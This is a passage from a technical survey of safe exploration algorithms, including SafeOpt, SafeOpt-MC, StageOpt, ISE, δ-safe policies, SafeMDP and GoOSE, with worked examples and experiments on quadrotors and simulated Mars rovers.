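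So these algorithms can visit an untried state without first establishing that it is safe. No step can cost more than 1, and they visit such states rarely enough that even the worst case fits the budget. This is how they avoid the result of Sridharan and Yoo from the previous section, in which a learner could never try actions beyond those already known to be safe. The approach is sensible for a budget of data or battery charge. But if the cost stands for a collision, "zero constraint violation" still allows a 4 in 9 chance of letting an untrained robot act freely.

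A smaller budget reduces that chance but also the slack. If episodes last 100 steps, each step in an unsafe state has a cost of 1, the budget is 0.01 and the starting policy never incurs any cost, CSTRL would at first act randomly in only one in 10,000 episodes. Li and colleagues also give a bound, with explicit constants, on how long a learner needs to run a known safe policy to estimate its cost if that cost is not given. For media streaming, with a slack of 4, the bound is roughly 1,000 episodes (for a run of a million episodes at 99% confidence). For the 100-step example, with a slack of 0.01, it is tens of billions.

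If the requirement is no violations at all, then $d = 0$. Expected cost can't be below zero, so no policy is strictly safe and none of the guarantees apply. The formula for $\psi$ gives 1 for any policy that might incur a cost, and the learner runs its starting policy forever. To leave it, the learner would have to rule out a cost in a state it has never visited, which it can't do with separate counts for each state.

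## Inferring the safety of untried points with Gaussian processes

SafeOpt is an algorithm that can certify an untried point as safe, because it extrapolates from nearby measurements with a Gaussian process (GP).

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos et al., 2015) introduced SafeOpt for tasks such as therapy after a spinal cord injury. Physicians implant an array of electrodes and look for the stimulation pattern that best helps the patient recover. Some patterns are painful, and nobody knows in advance which ones.

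Ordinary Bayesian optimisation also fits a GP to the results so far, but it picks the next point without considering safety. The standard GP-UCB rule, for example, picks the point with the highest upper confidence bound, which is the predicted value plus a multiple of the standard deviation. A point far from all the data has a large standard deviation, so GP-UCB may pick it even if it is unsafe. SafeOpt picks only from points that it has already certified as safe.

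Sui and colleagues assume that trials don't change the state of the system, so the learner doesn't have to check returnability. The next section drops this assumption.

### How SafeOpt picks a trial

SafeOpt needs a finite set $D$ of candidate points, a seed set $S_0$, a safety threshold $h$, a kernel and a Lipschitz constant $L$. In the original version, a single function $g$ is both the reward and the constraint function. The physician wants the strongest muscle response and never wants one below $h$. In round $t$, the algorithm does the following:

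1. It computes a confidence interval for every point from the GP's current mean and standard deviation,
$$Q_t(x) = \big[\mu_{t-1}(x) - \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x),\;\; \mu_{t-1}(x) + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x)\big],$$
and keeps only the part that overlaps with the intervals from all earlier rounds. Call the lower end of what remains $l_t(x)$, the upper end $u_t(x)$ and the width $w_t(x)$. The confidence multiplier $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ is the subject of a later section.

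2. It updates the certified safe set, using the lower bounds of points that it has already certified:
$$S_t = \bigcup_{x \in S_{t-1}} \big\{x' \in D : l_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h\big\}.$$

3. It finds the expanders, which are the certified points whose measurement could enlarge the set:
$$G_t = \big\{x \in S_t : u_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h \text{ for some } x' \in D \setminus S_t\big\}.$$

4. It finds the possible maximisers, which are the certified points that could still turn out to be the best:
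$$M_t = \big\{x \in S_t : u_t(x) \ge \max_{x' \in S_t} l_t(x')\big\}.$$

5. It measures the point in $G_t \cup M_t$ with the widest interval.

6. It adds the noisy reading to the GP's data and starts the next round.

The seeds begin with a lower bound of $h$, so they count as certified from the start. Since the intervals in step 1 can only get narrower, the certified safe set never shrinks.

Step 2 uses lower bounds because the certificate must hold even if the true value is as low as the interval allows. Step 3 uses upper bounds because a measurement is worth making if a good result would certify new points as safe.

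A simpler rule is to measure the most uncertain certified point. *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Schreiter et al., 2015) uses a criterion of this kind because the goal is to learn about a whole region, not just to find its best point. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) points out that, for optimisation, this wastes trials on parts of the function that don't matter for the task.

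### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the candidates lie on a line from 0 to 3.5, spaced 0.25 apart, with $h = 0$ and $L = 1$. The only seed is 0. The true safety values, which the learner can't see, are 1.0 at 0, 0.6 at 0.75, 0.3 at 1.25 and 0.15 at 1.5. For simplicity, assume that measuring a point once gives an interval that extends 0.1 either side of the true value. The table shows only the measurements at the edge of the certified set.

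| Point measured | Interval | Certified safe set extends to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 1.25 |
| 1.25 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 1.25 |
| 1.25, repeatedly | 0.25 to 0.35 | 1.5 |
| 1.5, repeatedly | 0.10 to 0.20 | 1.5 |

The lower bound of 0.9 at the seed certifies every candidate within a distance of 0.9, and the furthest of these is at 0.75. The GP tends to be least certain at the edge of the certified set, so SafeOpt measures 0.75 next. The lower bound there is 0.5, which certifies candidates up to 1.25. At 1.25 the lower bound is 0.2, which is less than the 0.25 distance to the next candidate, so the expansion stops.

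However, 1.25 is still an expander. Its upper bound is 0.4, so its true value could be high enough to certify 1.5, and SafeOpt will measure it again. If the noise in each reading is independent and the confidence multiplier stays the same, about four readings in total will halve the interval. The half-width is then 0.05 and the lower bound is 0.25, which is just enough to certify 1.5.

The first reading at 1.5 gives an interval from 0.05 to 0.25. Since a value of 0.25 would be just enough to certify 1.75, SafeOpt repeats this measurement too. The point 1.5 stops being an expander once its interval has narrowed to between 0.10 and 0.20. Further readings wouldn't help, because even an exact value of 0.15 can't certify a point 0.25 away. A finer grid would let the learner get closer to the true boundary. If there were a candidate at 1.6, for instance, the lower bound of 0.10 would certify it.

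None of the points at 0.75, 1.25 and 1.5 could be the best, since their upper bounds are all below the seed's lower bound of 0.9. SafeOpt keeps measuring them only because they are expanders. An algorithm that only looked for high values would soon stop measuring them and might never explore further along the line.

Sui and colleagues tested such an algorithm, Safe-UCB, which applies the GP-UCB rule inside the certified safe set. They drew 100 random functions from a two-dimensional GP on a 50 × 50 grid and ran each algorithm for 100 rounds from 100 different safe seeds per function. On average, SafeOpt got closer to the best reachable value. Safe-UCB sometimes got stuck because it neglected points at the edge of the certified set whose values were only just above the threshold. Both algorithms very rarely tried an unsafe point, whereas plain GP-UCB tried many.

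The researchers also tested the algorithms on recorded data. The spinal cord data came from 351 stimulations of injured rats, with 126 electrode configurations, each described by four numbers. GP-UCB soon picked a configuration below the safety threshold, while SafeOpt and Safe-UCB safely explored a large part of what they could reach. In another test, the algorithms recommended films, which counted as unsafe if the user rated them below the average of all ratings. For a user who had given *Return of the Jedi* top marks, GP-UCB's fourth recommendation was *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which fell below the threshold. SafeOpt's first four were all safe, and it very rarely made unsafe recommendations across all users. These tests met the theory's assumptions less closely than the tests on random functions, because the researchers had to estimate the kernels from data.

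### What the theorem guarantees

In the example, how far the learner got depended on how precisely it measured. Sui and colleagues define the region that a learner can certify in one step from a set $S$, if it knows $g$ to within $\varepsilon$ there, as

$$R_\varepsilon(S) = S \cup \big\{x \in D : g(x') - \varepsilon - L\,d(x,x') \ge h \text{ for some } x' \in S\big\}.$$

Starting from the seed set and repeating this step until nothing changes gives the safely reachable region, $\bar{R}_\varepsilon(S_0)$. In the example, the region ends at 1.25 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and at 1.5 for $\varepsilon = 0.05$ or less.

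The theorem assumes that $g$ respects the Lipschitz constant and the assumed bound on its RKHS norm, that the noise is bounded with an average of zero, and that every seed is safe. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, both of the following are then true:

- Every point that SafeOpt ever tries has a safety value of at least $h$.
- After a finite number of rounds, the certified point with the highest lower bound has a value within $\varepsilon$ of the best value in $\bar{R}_\varepsilon(S_0)$.

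With $\delta = 0.05$, the chance of even one violation over the whole run is at most 5%, however many rounds it lasts. The theorem doesn't limit what happens in the remaining 5% of cases, where the intervals may be wrong and the learner may violate the constraint repeatedly.

The first part follows almost directly from the intervals, because the Lipschitz rule certifies only safe points if every interval contains the true value in every round. For the second part, Sui and colleagues divide the run into stages, each lasting until the certified safe set changes. Within a stage, SafeOpt keeps measuring whichever expander or possible maximiser has the widest interval, so the maximum width among these points shrinks. Once all the expanders' intervals are narrower than $\varepsilon$, either the next round enlarges the set, or the set already contains all of $\bar{R}_\varepsilon(S_0)$. The set can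 grow only finitely many times because there are finitely many candidates.

The proof also gives a bound on the number of rounds. It is the smallest $t^*$ for which

$$\frac{t^*}{\beta_{t^*}\gamma_{t^*}} \ge \frac{C_1\big(|\bar{R}_0(S_0)| + 1\big)}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad C_1 = \frac{8}{\log(1 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^{-2})},$$

where $\gamma_t$ is the information gain from $t$ measurements. The bound is very loose. Suppose the learner can reach all 2,500 points of a 50 × 50 grid, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The right-hand side is then about 430,000, and multiplying by $\beta_{t^*}\gamma_{t^*}$ makes the number of rounds larger still. In their own tests on a grid of this size, Sui and colleagues ran SafeOpt for 100 rounds.

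### Safe regions that the learner can't reach

Now suppose that the line in the example has a second safe region. The true value falls to −0.05 at 1.75 and −0.1 at 2, then rises to 0.1 at 2.25, 0.75 at 3 and 1.2 at 3.5. The best point on the line is therefore 3.5. SafeOpt never reaches that point and returns the seed, which has a value of 1.0, as the best setting.

To certify 2.25 from 1.5, the learner would need a lower bound of at least 0.75 at 1.5, where the true value is only 0.15, so more data can't help. A higher value on the near side of the gap wouldn't help either. When the Lipschitz rule certifies a point, it also certifies every candidate closer to the point it started from. To certify a point beyond the gap, it would have to certify the gap too, which is impossible if $L$ is correct.

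This is why the theorem compares SafeOpt with the best point in the safely reachable region and not with the global optimum. Sui and colleagues note that no algorithm that can learn $g$ only to within $\varepsilon$ can certify anything outside that region. Reaching the second region requires a seed there. If the designer also knew that 3 was safe, one measurement of it would give a lower bound of 0.65 and certify everything from 2.5 to 3.5. But someone has to know about that seed before learning starts, and measurements from the first region don't show whether a second one exists.

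### Separate safety functions, and no Lipschitz constant

The original SafeOpt treats only a low reward as unsafe. This doesn't suit many robots, because a controller that reacts strongly to errors can follow a path closely on average and still overshoot or demand more from the motors than they can deliver. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore extended the algorithm to a reward $f$ and any number of constraint functions $g_1, \dots, g_q$, such as the robot's smallest distance from an obstacle during the trial.

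Their version, SafeOpt-MC, fits a GP to all the functions together and subtracts each threshold so that $h = 0$ throughout. It certifies only settings that pass the test for every constraint function. Possible maximisers depend on $f$, and expanders on the constraint functions. Each trial measures every function, and the algorithm picks the expander or possible maximiser with the widest interval for any function. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that both parts of the theorem still hold.

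In practice they also dropped the Lipschitz constant, because it is hard to choose and the kernel already contains an assumption about how fast the functions change. The certified safe set becomes

$$S_n = S_0 \cup \big\{x \in D : l_n^i(x) \ge 0 \text{ for every constraint } i\big\},$$

where $l_n^i(x)$ is now simply the GP's lower confidence bound for constraint $i$. The table for the drone's stability margin in the first section used the same rule. Sui and colleagues had suggested it as an option, and Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) had already used it in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*.

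The guarantee against violations still holds after this change, because a point whose whole interval is above zero is safe whenever the interval is correct. But Berkenkamp and colleagues could no longer prove that the learner eventually certifies the whole safely reachable region. The practical version also doesn't intersect each interval with the earlier ones, so a setting can lose its certificate after a bad reading. Finding expanders takes more computation too. For each candidate, the algorithm updates the GP with a hypothetical measurement at the upper bound and counts how many new settings this would certify.

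Without the Lipschitz rule, the argument about gaps no longer applies automatically. A periodic kernel, for example, could strongly correlate a tested setting with one on the far side of an unsafe region, and the method could then certify the far setting as safe. Under the usual kernels, correlation falls with distance, so the uncertainty beyond a wide gap stays too large to certify any setting there.

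Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, describe a method that makes the opposite simplification. LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation) certifies settings as safe using a known Lipschitz constant and a known bound on the noise, so its safety doesn't depend on choosing the right kernel. However, somebody has to supply the constant, which the review suggests estimating from a simulation or a sensitivity analysis.

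### Tuning a quadrotor without crashing it

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested their practical version on a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small quadrotor with a proprietary onboard controller that they couldn't model. An overhead camera system tracked its position. In the first experiment, the algorithm tuned two gains of an outer controller, one for position errors and one for velocity errors. In each five-second trial, the drone had to move one metre to a new position.

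Both gains could range from −0.6 to 0.1, and the researchers deliberately included positive values, which were certain to cause a crash. The starting setting of −0.4 for both gains was stable but performed poorly, and the only constraint was that other settings shouldn't perform much worse. The kernel reflected a cautious assumption that changing a gain by 0.05 to 0.1 could make a large difference, and the confidence multiplier was fixed at 2.

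The first few trials stayed close to the starting setting. The algorithm then spread out its trials to enlarge the certified set, and finally concentrated on the settings with the best performance. After 30 trials, none of them unsafe, it had found a controller with a fast, smooth response. This is encouraging, but 30 trials are too few to show that violations are rare. If the trials had been independent, there would have been a 5% chance of seeing no violations even at a violation rate of almost 10% per trial.

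In the second experiment, the algorithm tuned two parameters of a nonlinear controller, a damping ratio and a time constant that determined how quickly the drone corrected its position. The reward was based on the average distance from the target, and at first the researchers again used the same measure to define safety. Shorter time constants brought the drone to its target faster, so the algorithm, which had started at 0.9, certified values as low as 0.3 as safe. But such short time constants also amplified the noise in the measurements. The researchers stopped the experiment after the first serious crash.

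The tracking error hadn't got worse as the drone approached the dangerous settings, so it couldn't serve as a warning. Drones that are about to lose control often oscillate, so Berkenkamp and colleagues added a second constraint, a maximum angular velocity of 0.5 radians per second. The manoeuvre is hard to perform below 0.4, which left a margin of about 0.1. With this constraint, the algorithm stopped before reaching the dangerous settings and instead raised the damping ratio, which allowed a slightly shorter time constant within the limit.

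In the third experiment, the drone flew in a circle of one-metre radius at one metre per second. It had to keep its average tracking error below 0.2 metres and its angular velocity below the same limit as before, and the algorithm again tried only safe settings. The researchers then made speed an extra input to the GP, so that measurements at one speed also gave information about similar speeds. They repeatedly chose the highest speed at which they could use the GP to certify at least one setting as safe. The drone reached 1.8 metres per second, but couldn't stay within the tracking limit at higher speeds. The best settings changed as the speed increased, because aggressive corrections that worked well at low speed became unsafe at high speed.

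### Separating expansion from optimisation

SafeOpt decides what to measure by comparing the uncertainty of expanders with that of possible maximisers. This comparison can be difficult when the reward and constraint functions have different units or scales. For example, the confidence intervals for a reward in metres and an angular velocity in radians per second aren't directly comparable. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest rescaling them.

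*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang, Burdick and Yue, 2018) introduced StageOpt, which avoids the comparison by expanding the safe set first and optimizing the reward afterward. The first stage measures only expanders, until the remaining uncertainty about all the constraint functions is below an accuracy $\varepsilon$. The second stage applies the GP-UCB rule to the reward within the certified safe set. Each constraint function has its own threshold and Lipschitz constant. A learner limited to a small number of trials may use most of them on expansion and have few left for finding the best setting.

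The Lipschitz constant affects efficiency here as well as safety, because it determines which points count as expanders. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022) show this in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* with the constraint function $g(x) = e^{-x} + 0.05$, which is far above the threshold of zero on the left and falls close to it on the right. They certified points with the GP alone, so the constant affected only the choice of expanders. When it was too small, nearly every point counted as an expander, and StageOpt wasted measurements on the left, where it was unlikely to certify anything new. When it was too large, no expanders remained once the predicted value got close to the threshold, and exploration stopped early.

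Bottero and colleagues' own algorithm, ISE, needs no Lipschitz constant. It asks which safe measurement would reveal most about whether some other point is safe. Let $\Psi(z)$ be 1 if $z$ is safe and 0 if it isn't. The GP gives a probability for each, and the entropy $H[\Psi(z)]$ measures how uncertain the answer is. It is 1 bit if $z$ has a 50% chance of being unsafe and about 0.08 bits if the chance is 1%. The expected benefit of a measurement $y$ at $x$ is the average reduction in this entropy:

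$$I(x; z) = H[\Psi(z)] - \mathbb{E}_y\big[H[\Psi(z) \mid x, y]\big].$$

ISE searches over pairs of a certified point $x$ and any point $z$, and measures the $x$ from the pair with the largest value. Measuring $x$ reveals almost nothing about a distant $z$, even though that $z$ may be highly uncertain. A $z$ deep inside the certified set is closely related to $x$ but is already predicted to be safe. The best pairs therefore usually have $x$ near the edge of the certified set and $z$ just outside it. Bottero and colleagues use a close approximation to the entropy because the exact average has no simple formula.

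They ran ISE on 100 random functions from a two-dimensional GP, with 100 measurements each. It certified at least as much of the domain as StageOpt did with any of the Lipschitz constants they tried, with a similar rate of violations. It did about as well as Berkenkamp and colleagues' method, which uses hypothetical good measurements to find expanders, so much of the advantage over StageOpt may come from dropping the Lipschitz constant. On a simulated cart-pole with three controller parameters, ISE and StageOpt were about equally efficient.

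ISE's exploration guarantee is weaker than SafeOpt's. If the certified safe set stops growing, the GP's uncertainty eventually falls below any chosen level throughout the set. The learner therefore can't leave a promising part of the set unmeasured forever, but it isn't guaranteed to reach everything in $\bar{R}_\varepsilon(S_0)$. However, ISE works on continuous domains, while SafeOpt and StageOpt need a finite list of candidates. Bottero and colleagues found that this requirement makes SafeOpt-like methods difficult to apply beyond three dimensions, and showed ISE expanding its safe set in five. A later section covers variants that handle more dimensions by searching along one line at a time.

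### Where engineers have used these methods

Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 papers, published up to 2025, in which Bayesian optimisation tuned a controller or robot directly on hardware. Sixteen of them used safe exploration, and 57 used the basic method without constraints or other extensions. Many of the safe applications are laboratory demonstrations on systems such as quadrotors, a rotary pendulum and miniature racing cars. Others involve legged robots, electrical drives, and high-precision motion systems for the semiconductor industry. The review also describes a Lipschitz-only method used to tune a car's steering controller.

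Some of these projects, on legged robots and rotary drives, add an extra input to safe exploration, much as Berkenkamp and colleagues did with speed. Another project tuned the position controller of a quadrotor whose dynamics changed over time. Old measurements can then become misleading, so the learner has to decide when to discard them.

In most of the safe applications in the review, researchers fixed the kernel's parameters before the first trial and set the confidence multiplier to 2 or 3 instead of deriving it from the theory. Stenger and colleagues say that this often invalidates the formal guarantee, although it can still make the learner usefully cautious. Researchers on one of these projects, on autonomous racing, reported constraint violations and traced them to badly chosen kernel parameters.

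## Making sure there is always a way back

Unlike a learner that uses SafeOpt, a rover on Mars has to drive to each place it measures, so it needs to check that it can get back. Suppose a crater has a firm, level floor and sides that the rover can safely drive down but not up. Every move on the way in is safe, but once the rover reaches the bottom, it must either stay there for good or risk damage by trying to climb out.

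### Ergodicity and δ-safe policies

A crater like this violates ergodicity, the usual assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel let the user choose the probability with which the agent must be able to return. They considered requiring the agent to go only where a return is certain, but this would forbid almost everything, because in most environments there is a small chance that an unlucky sequence of events breaks the system.

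Their definition involves a home state $s_0$, an outbound policy $\pi_o$ and a recall time $T$, when someone ends the experiment (a helicopter may be running out of fuel, for example). The outbound policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\Pr\big(\text{the agent gets back to } s_0 \;\big|\; P,\ \pi_o \text{ until } T,\ \text{then } \pi_r\big)\Big] \ge \delta.$$

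The agent doesn't know the transition function $P$, so $\mathbb{E}_P$ averages over all the functions it considers possible, weighted by how likely it thinks each is. A higher $\delta$ is safer here, whereas in SafeOpt's theorem $\delta$ was the probability of failure. The recall time is random, with a fixed chance $\kappa$ of a recall at each step. If $\kappa$ is 0.001, the recall comes after about 1,000 steps on average.

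### Three simpler definitions that fail

Moldovan and Abbeel give counter-examples to three definitions that look more natural.

Safety has to be defined for policies, because a list of safe states and actions doesn't account for how often the agent uses them. In Moldovan and Abbeel's example, two policies use the same state and action, but one is safe at a level of 0.8 and the other is certain to end in a state with no exit. Or suppose that a rover has a 1% chance of sliding into a pit each time it crosses a certain slope. Its chance of avoiding the pit is 99% under a policy that crosses once, but less than 1% under a policy that crosses 500 times.

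The δ-safe definition evaluates a single return policy across all the worlds the agent considers possible. Checking only that each of these worlds contains a way home would ignore the agent's uncertainty about which one it is in. Suppose a valley has a northern and a southern exit. One leads home and the other ends in a chasm, and the agent thinks both arrangements equally likely. The valley passes this check because there is a way home in either case, but an agent that has to choose an exit without knowing which leads home has only a 50% chance of getting there.

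The third idea is to average the possible transition functions into one model and check for safety in that model. Suppose the only way home is through a door that is either permanently locked or permanently unlocked, with equal probability. In the average model, each push opens the door with probability 0.5, so the chance that it opens within ten pushes is 99.9%. In reality, more pushes don't help if the door is locked, so the agent's chance of getting home is 50%.

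### A stricter condition that is easier to check

Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so there is probably no algorithm that solves every case quickly. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this with a reduction from 3SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three options, such as "$x$ is true, or $y$ is false, or $z$ is true", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of truth values makes at least one option in every clause true. Moldovan and Abbeel turn the formula into a map on which the agent has to pass through one option from each clause to get home, and it can leave an option only if that option is true. The agent considers all assignments equally likely, so it has some chance of getting home exactly when at least one assignment satisfies the formula.

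To get around this, they use a stricter condition that is easy to compute. It starts from the average model, with transition probabilities $\bar{p}$, but subtracts a penalty for each action whose result is uncertain:

$$\zeta(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\max\{0,\; \bar{p}(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\}\big].$$

The penalty is zero if the agent knows exactly what the action does. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that the average model with this penalty never overestimates the agent's chance of getting home. The task then splits into two problems that standard methods can solve.

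The first is an ordinary MDP that gives the best return policy. Let $v(s)$ be the lower bound on the probability of getting home from $s$. It is 1 at home, and in every other state it is

$$v(s) = \max_a \Big[-\zeta(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \bar{p}(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')\Big].$$

The second is a constrained MDP that gives the outbound policy. The agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, subject to

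$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} (1-\kappa)^t \big(\kappa\, v(s_t) - (1-\kappa)\,\zeta(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big] \ge \delta,$$

where the average is over the steps of the average model. The factor $(1-\kappa)^t\kappa$ is the probability that the recall comes at step $t$, and $v(s_t)$ bounds the chance of getting home from there. The remaining term is the penalty for uncertainty on the way out. After every move, the agent updates its beliefs and solves both problems again.

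In the door example, pushing has a penalty of 0.5, so $v = -0.5 + 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5\,v$, which gives $v = 0$. The true chance is 0.5, so the bound is correct but very cautious, and the agent wouldn't go through the door at any positive $\delta$. Halving the penalty would give $v = 0.5$, the true chance. Moldovan and Abbeel also found in tests on small grids that the penalty was about twice as large as necessary.

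They then simulated a rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, using real terrain data and a grid of 20-metre squares. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45° but could climb only 5°. Without a safety constraint, it soon got stuck in a crater, and in 15,000 steps it reduced the entropy of its terrain map, a measure of the remaining uncertainty, by only 3,214. When it had to preserve a way back, it reduced the entropy by 7,680 at $\delta = 0.98$, 12,660 at $\delta = 0.90$ and 35,975 at $\delta = 0.70$. Using the average model without the penalty, at $\delta = 0.98$, did as badly as using no constraint. The safe versions took about 5 to 11 seconds to plan each step, compared with 1.6 seconds for the unsafe one.

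The method doesn't guarantee that the agent will eventually explore everything it safely could, and it requires solving a large linear programme at every step.

### SafeMDP

Turchetta and colleagues' SafeMDP algorithm guarantees complete exploration but requires more knowledge of the transitions. The MDP must be finite, and the agent must know exactly which state $f(s,a)$ each action leads to. Only the constraint function $g$ is unknown, and the agent models it with a Gaussian process, as in SafeOpt. Because an action always has the same result, crossing a slope 500 times is no riskier than crossing it once, so Moldovan and Abbeel's objection to lists of safe states no longer applies.

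Turchetta and colleagues define three sets. They write $R^{\text{safe}}_\varepsilon(S)$ for the region that SafeOpt could certify in one step from a set $S$ in which the agent knows $g$ to within $\varepsilon$. The states that the agent can reach from $S$ in at most one move are

$$R^{\text{reach}}(S) = S \cup \{s : s = f(s',a) \text{ for some } s' \in S \text{ and action } a\}.$$

Now let $X$ be a set of states that the agent may pass through on its way back to $S$. The states from which it can return in at most one move are

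$$R^{\text{ret}}(X, S) = S \cup \{s \in X : f(s,a) \in S \text{ for some action } a\}.$$

Repeating this last step until nothing changes gives $\bar{R}^{\text{ret}}(X,S)$, the states from which the agent can return by a path of any length through $X$. A state is fit to visit only if it belongs to all three sets:

$$R_\varepsilon(S) = R^{\text{safe}}_\varepsilon(S) \,\cap\, R^{\text{reach}}(S) \,\cap\, \bar{R}^{\text{ret}}\big(R^{\text{safe}}_\varepsilon(S),\, S\big).$$

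For example, suppose a robot is exploring an old building with one-way doors from room A to room B, from B to C, and from C back to A. It has the floor plan but doesn't know which floors can carry its weight. A floor is safe if its strength is at least 0, strength changes by at most 1 per metre, and B and C are one and two metres from A. The robot starts in A, where its first readings put the strength between 1.9 and 2.3. The strength must then be at least 0.9 in B, but it could be as low as −0.1 in C. Room B is safe and reachable, but its only exit leads to a room that might not be safe, so the robot stays in A. More readings narrow the range in A to between 2.0 and 2.2, so the strength in C must be at least 0. The robot may now enter B, because it can get back to A safely through C. It may enter C one round later, since C is two moves away from A.

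SafeMDP maintains two sets. $S_t$ contains the states that it has certified as meeting the threshold, and $\hat{S}_t$ contains those that the agent may also visit. In each round it does the following:

1. It computes a confidence interval for every state, as in SafeOpt.
2. It uses the lower bounds in $\hat{S}_{t-1}$ and the Lipschitz constant to find $S_t$.
3. It puts a state from $S_t$ into $\hat{S}_t$ if the agent can reach it from $\hat{S}_{t-1}$ in at most one move and can return to $\hat{S}_{t-1}$ through $S_t$.
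4. It finds the expanders in $\hat{S}_t$ and picks the one with the widest interval.
5. It moves the agent there along the shortest safe path.
6. It takes a measurement and updates the Gaussian process.

The algorithm stops when no expander has an interval wider than $\varepsilon$. The path in step 5 always exists if the agent can travel between any two states of the seed set without leaving the set. A seed set with only one state meets this condition if the agent can stay put there. The path may be long, because the algorithm picks the most uncertain expander regardless of distance.

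Under assumptions like those of SafeOpt's theorem, Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every state along the agent's path meets the threshold. With the same probability, the agent needs only a finite number of measurements to certify every state that can be reached by applying $R_\varepsilon$ repeatedly to the seed set. A later section covers how fast the number of measurements grows.

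### The rover and the crater

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on terrain data for a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, divided into one-metre squares. The simulated rover could move up, down, left or right. They assumed it could handle slopes of up to 30°, although Moldovan and Abbeel had assumed 5° for the same rover, and set the safety threshold at 25° to be cautious. This lets the rover climb up to 47 cm per metre, compared with 58 cm at 30°.

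Safety here depends on the direction of travel, because the rover can drive down some slopes that it can't climb. The researchers therefore added an extra state for each action, between the squares where the rover starts and ends, and applied the constraint to these states. The Gaussian process modelled the height of the ground, so it also predicted the height difference between neighbouring squares.

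The rover started in a fairly flat area between a hill it couldn't climb and a crater it couldn't leave. Each strategy ran for 525 iterations or until it first attempted an unsafe action.

| Strategy | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area, with no unsafe action |
| Safe and returnable, but without expanders | No unsafe action, but explored only a small part of the area |
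| Safe, without a returnability check | Soon got stuck in a state with no safe path to its next target |
| Returnable, without a safety threshold | Drove over the edge of the crater and later attempted an unsafe action |
| Random moves | Explored for a while, then attempted an unsafe action |

The returnability check was useless without the safety threshold because the transition model represents Mars as flat, so the rover can always drive back, even from the bottom of the crater. SafeMDP explored the ground around the crater without going in. It left out some safe squares near the edge because it would have needed more data to certify them.

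The experiment is good evidence that the agent needs both checks, but it doesn't test the theorem. Turchetta and colleagues fixed $\beta$ at 2, so each confidence interval extends about 1.4 standard deviations either side of the prediction, while the theorem would require hundreds. They also certified squares using the Gaussian process alone, with the Lipschitz constant used only to find expanders, and had to tune the kernel to make exploration both safe and reasonably fast. With their looser setting, they aim for safety in each iteration separately, so the risk can add up over a long run. The agent took no unsafe actions on one piece of terrain, but this doesn't show how often it would take them elsewhere.

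### Exploring only where the task requires it

SafeMDP certifies everything it can, even if the rover only needs to reach one rock. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) drops the requirement to learn the whole safe set. Its algorithm, GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration), is an add-on for an existing algorithm that ignores safety. That algorithm suggests where to go, and GoOSE finds out whether going there is safe.

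GoOSE keeps a pessimistic and an optimistic safe set. The pessimistic set contains the states that are safe even if $g$ is as low as its confidence intervals allow. The optimistic set contains those that could still turn out to be safe if $g$ is as high as the intervals allow. Both include the checks for reachability and returnability. The existing algorithm must choose its suggestion from the optimistic set. If the suggestion is also in the pessimistic set, the agent goes there. Otherwise GoOSE does the following:

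1. It ranks the states that are in the optimistic set but not yet certified, for example by how short a path they offer to the suggested state.
2. It finds the highest-ranked state that a good measurement somewhere in the pessimistic set could certify.
3. Among the places where such a measurement is possible, it picks the one with the widest confidence interval and measures there.
4. It updates both sets, and repeats until it has either certified the suggested state or removed it from the optimistic set. If it removes the state, it asks for another suggestion.

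If every state has the same rank, GoOSE chooses its measurements in the same way as SafeMDP. In every round, it also expands the pessimistic set as far as the current data allow, so the robot in the old building would add rooms B and C together.

GoOSE has the same safety guarantee as SafeMDP, whatever ranking it uses. A bad ranking can waste measurements, and in the worst case GoOSE may still have to explore everything.

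Turchetta and colleagues compared GoOSE with SafeMDP on maps of 16 places on Mars, with four start-goal pairs for each. They also included SafeExpOpt-MDP, an earlier algorithm by Wachi and others that weighs reward against exploration but may fail to find a path even if a safe one exists. The table shows averages relative to SafeMDP, which can't take goals into account.

| | Measurements before finding a path | Cost of travel while exploring | Computing time per iteration |
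|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMDP | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GoOSE | 30.0% | 12.7% | 37.8% |
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | 38.4% | 0.7% | 518% |

GoOSE needed the fewest measurements, but the rover travelled far less with SafeExpOpt-MDP. The researchers suggest that GoOSE could reduce travel by ranking distant states lower. As in the SafeMDP experiment, they used a fixed confidence multiplier (3 this time) instead of the theorem's value. They also fitted the kernel to 1,000 noisy measurements from each map before the rover set off, reasoning that satellite images could provide such data.

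*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) addresses a different limitation. A rover usually has a goal, such as collecting scientific data, but the location of the best data may be unknown in advance. The paper's algorithm, SNO-MDP, therefore models the reward with a second Gaussian process. Like StageOpt, it first expands the certified safe set and then maximises reward inside it.

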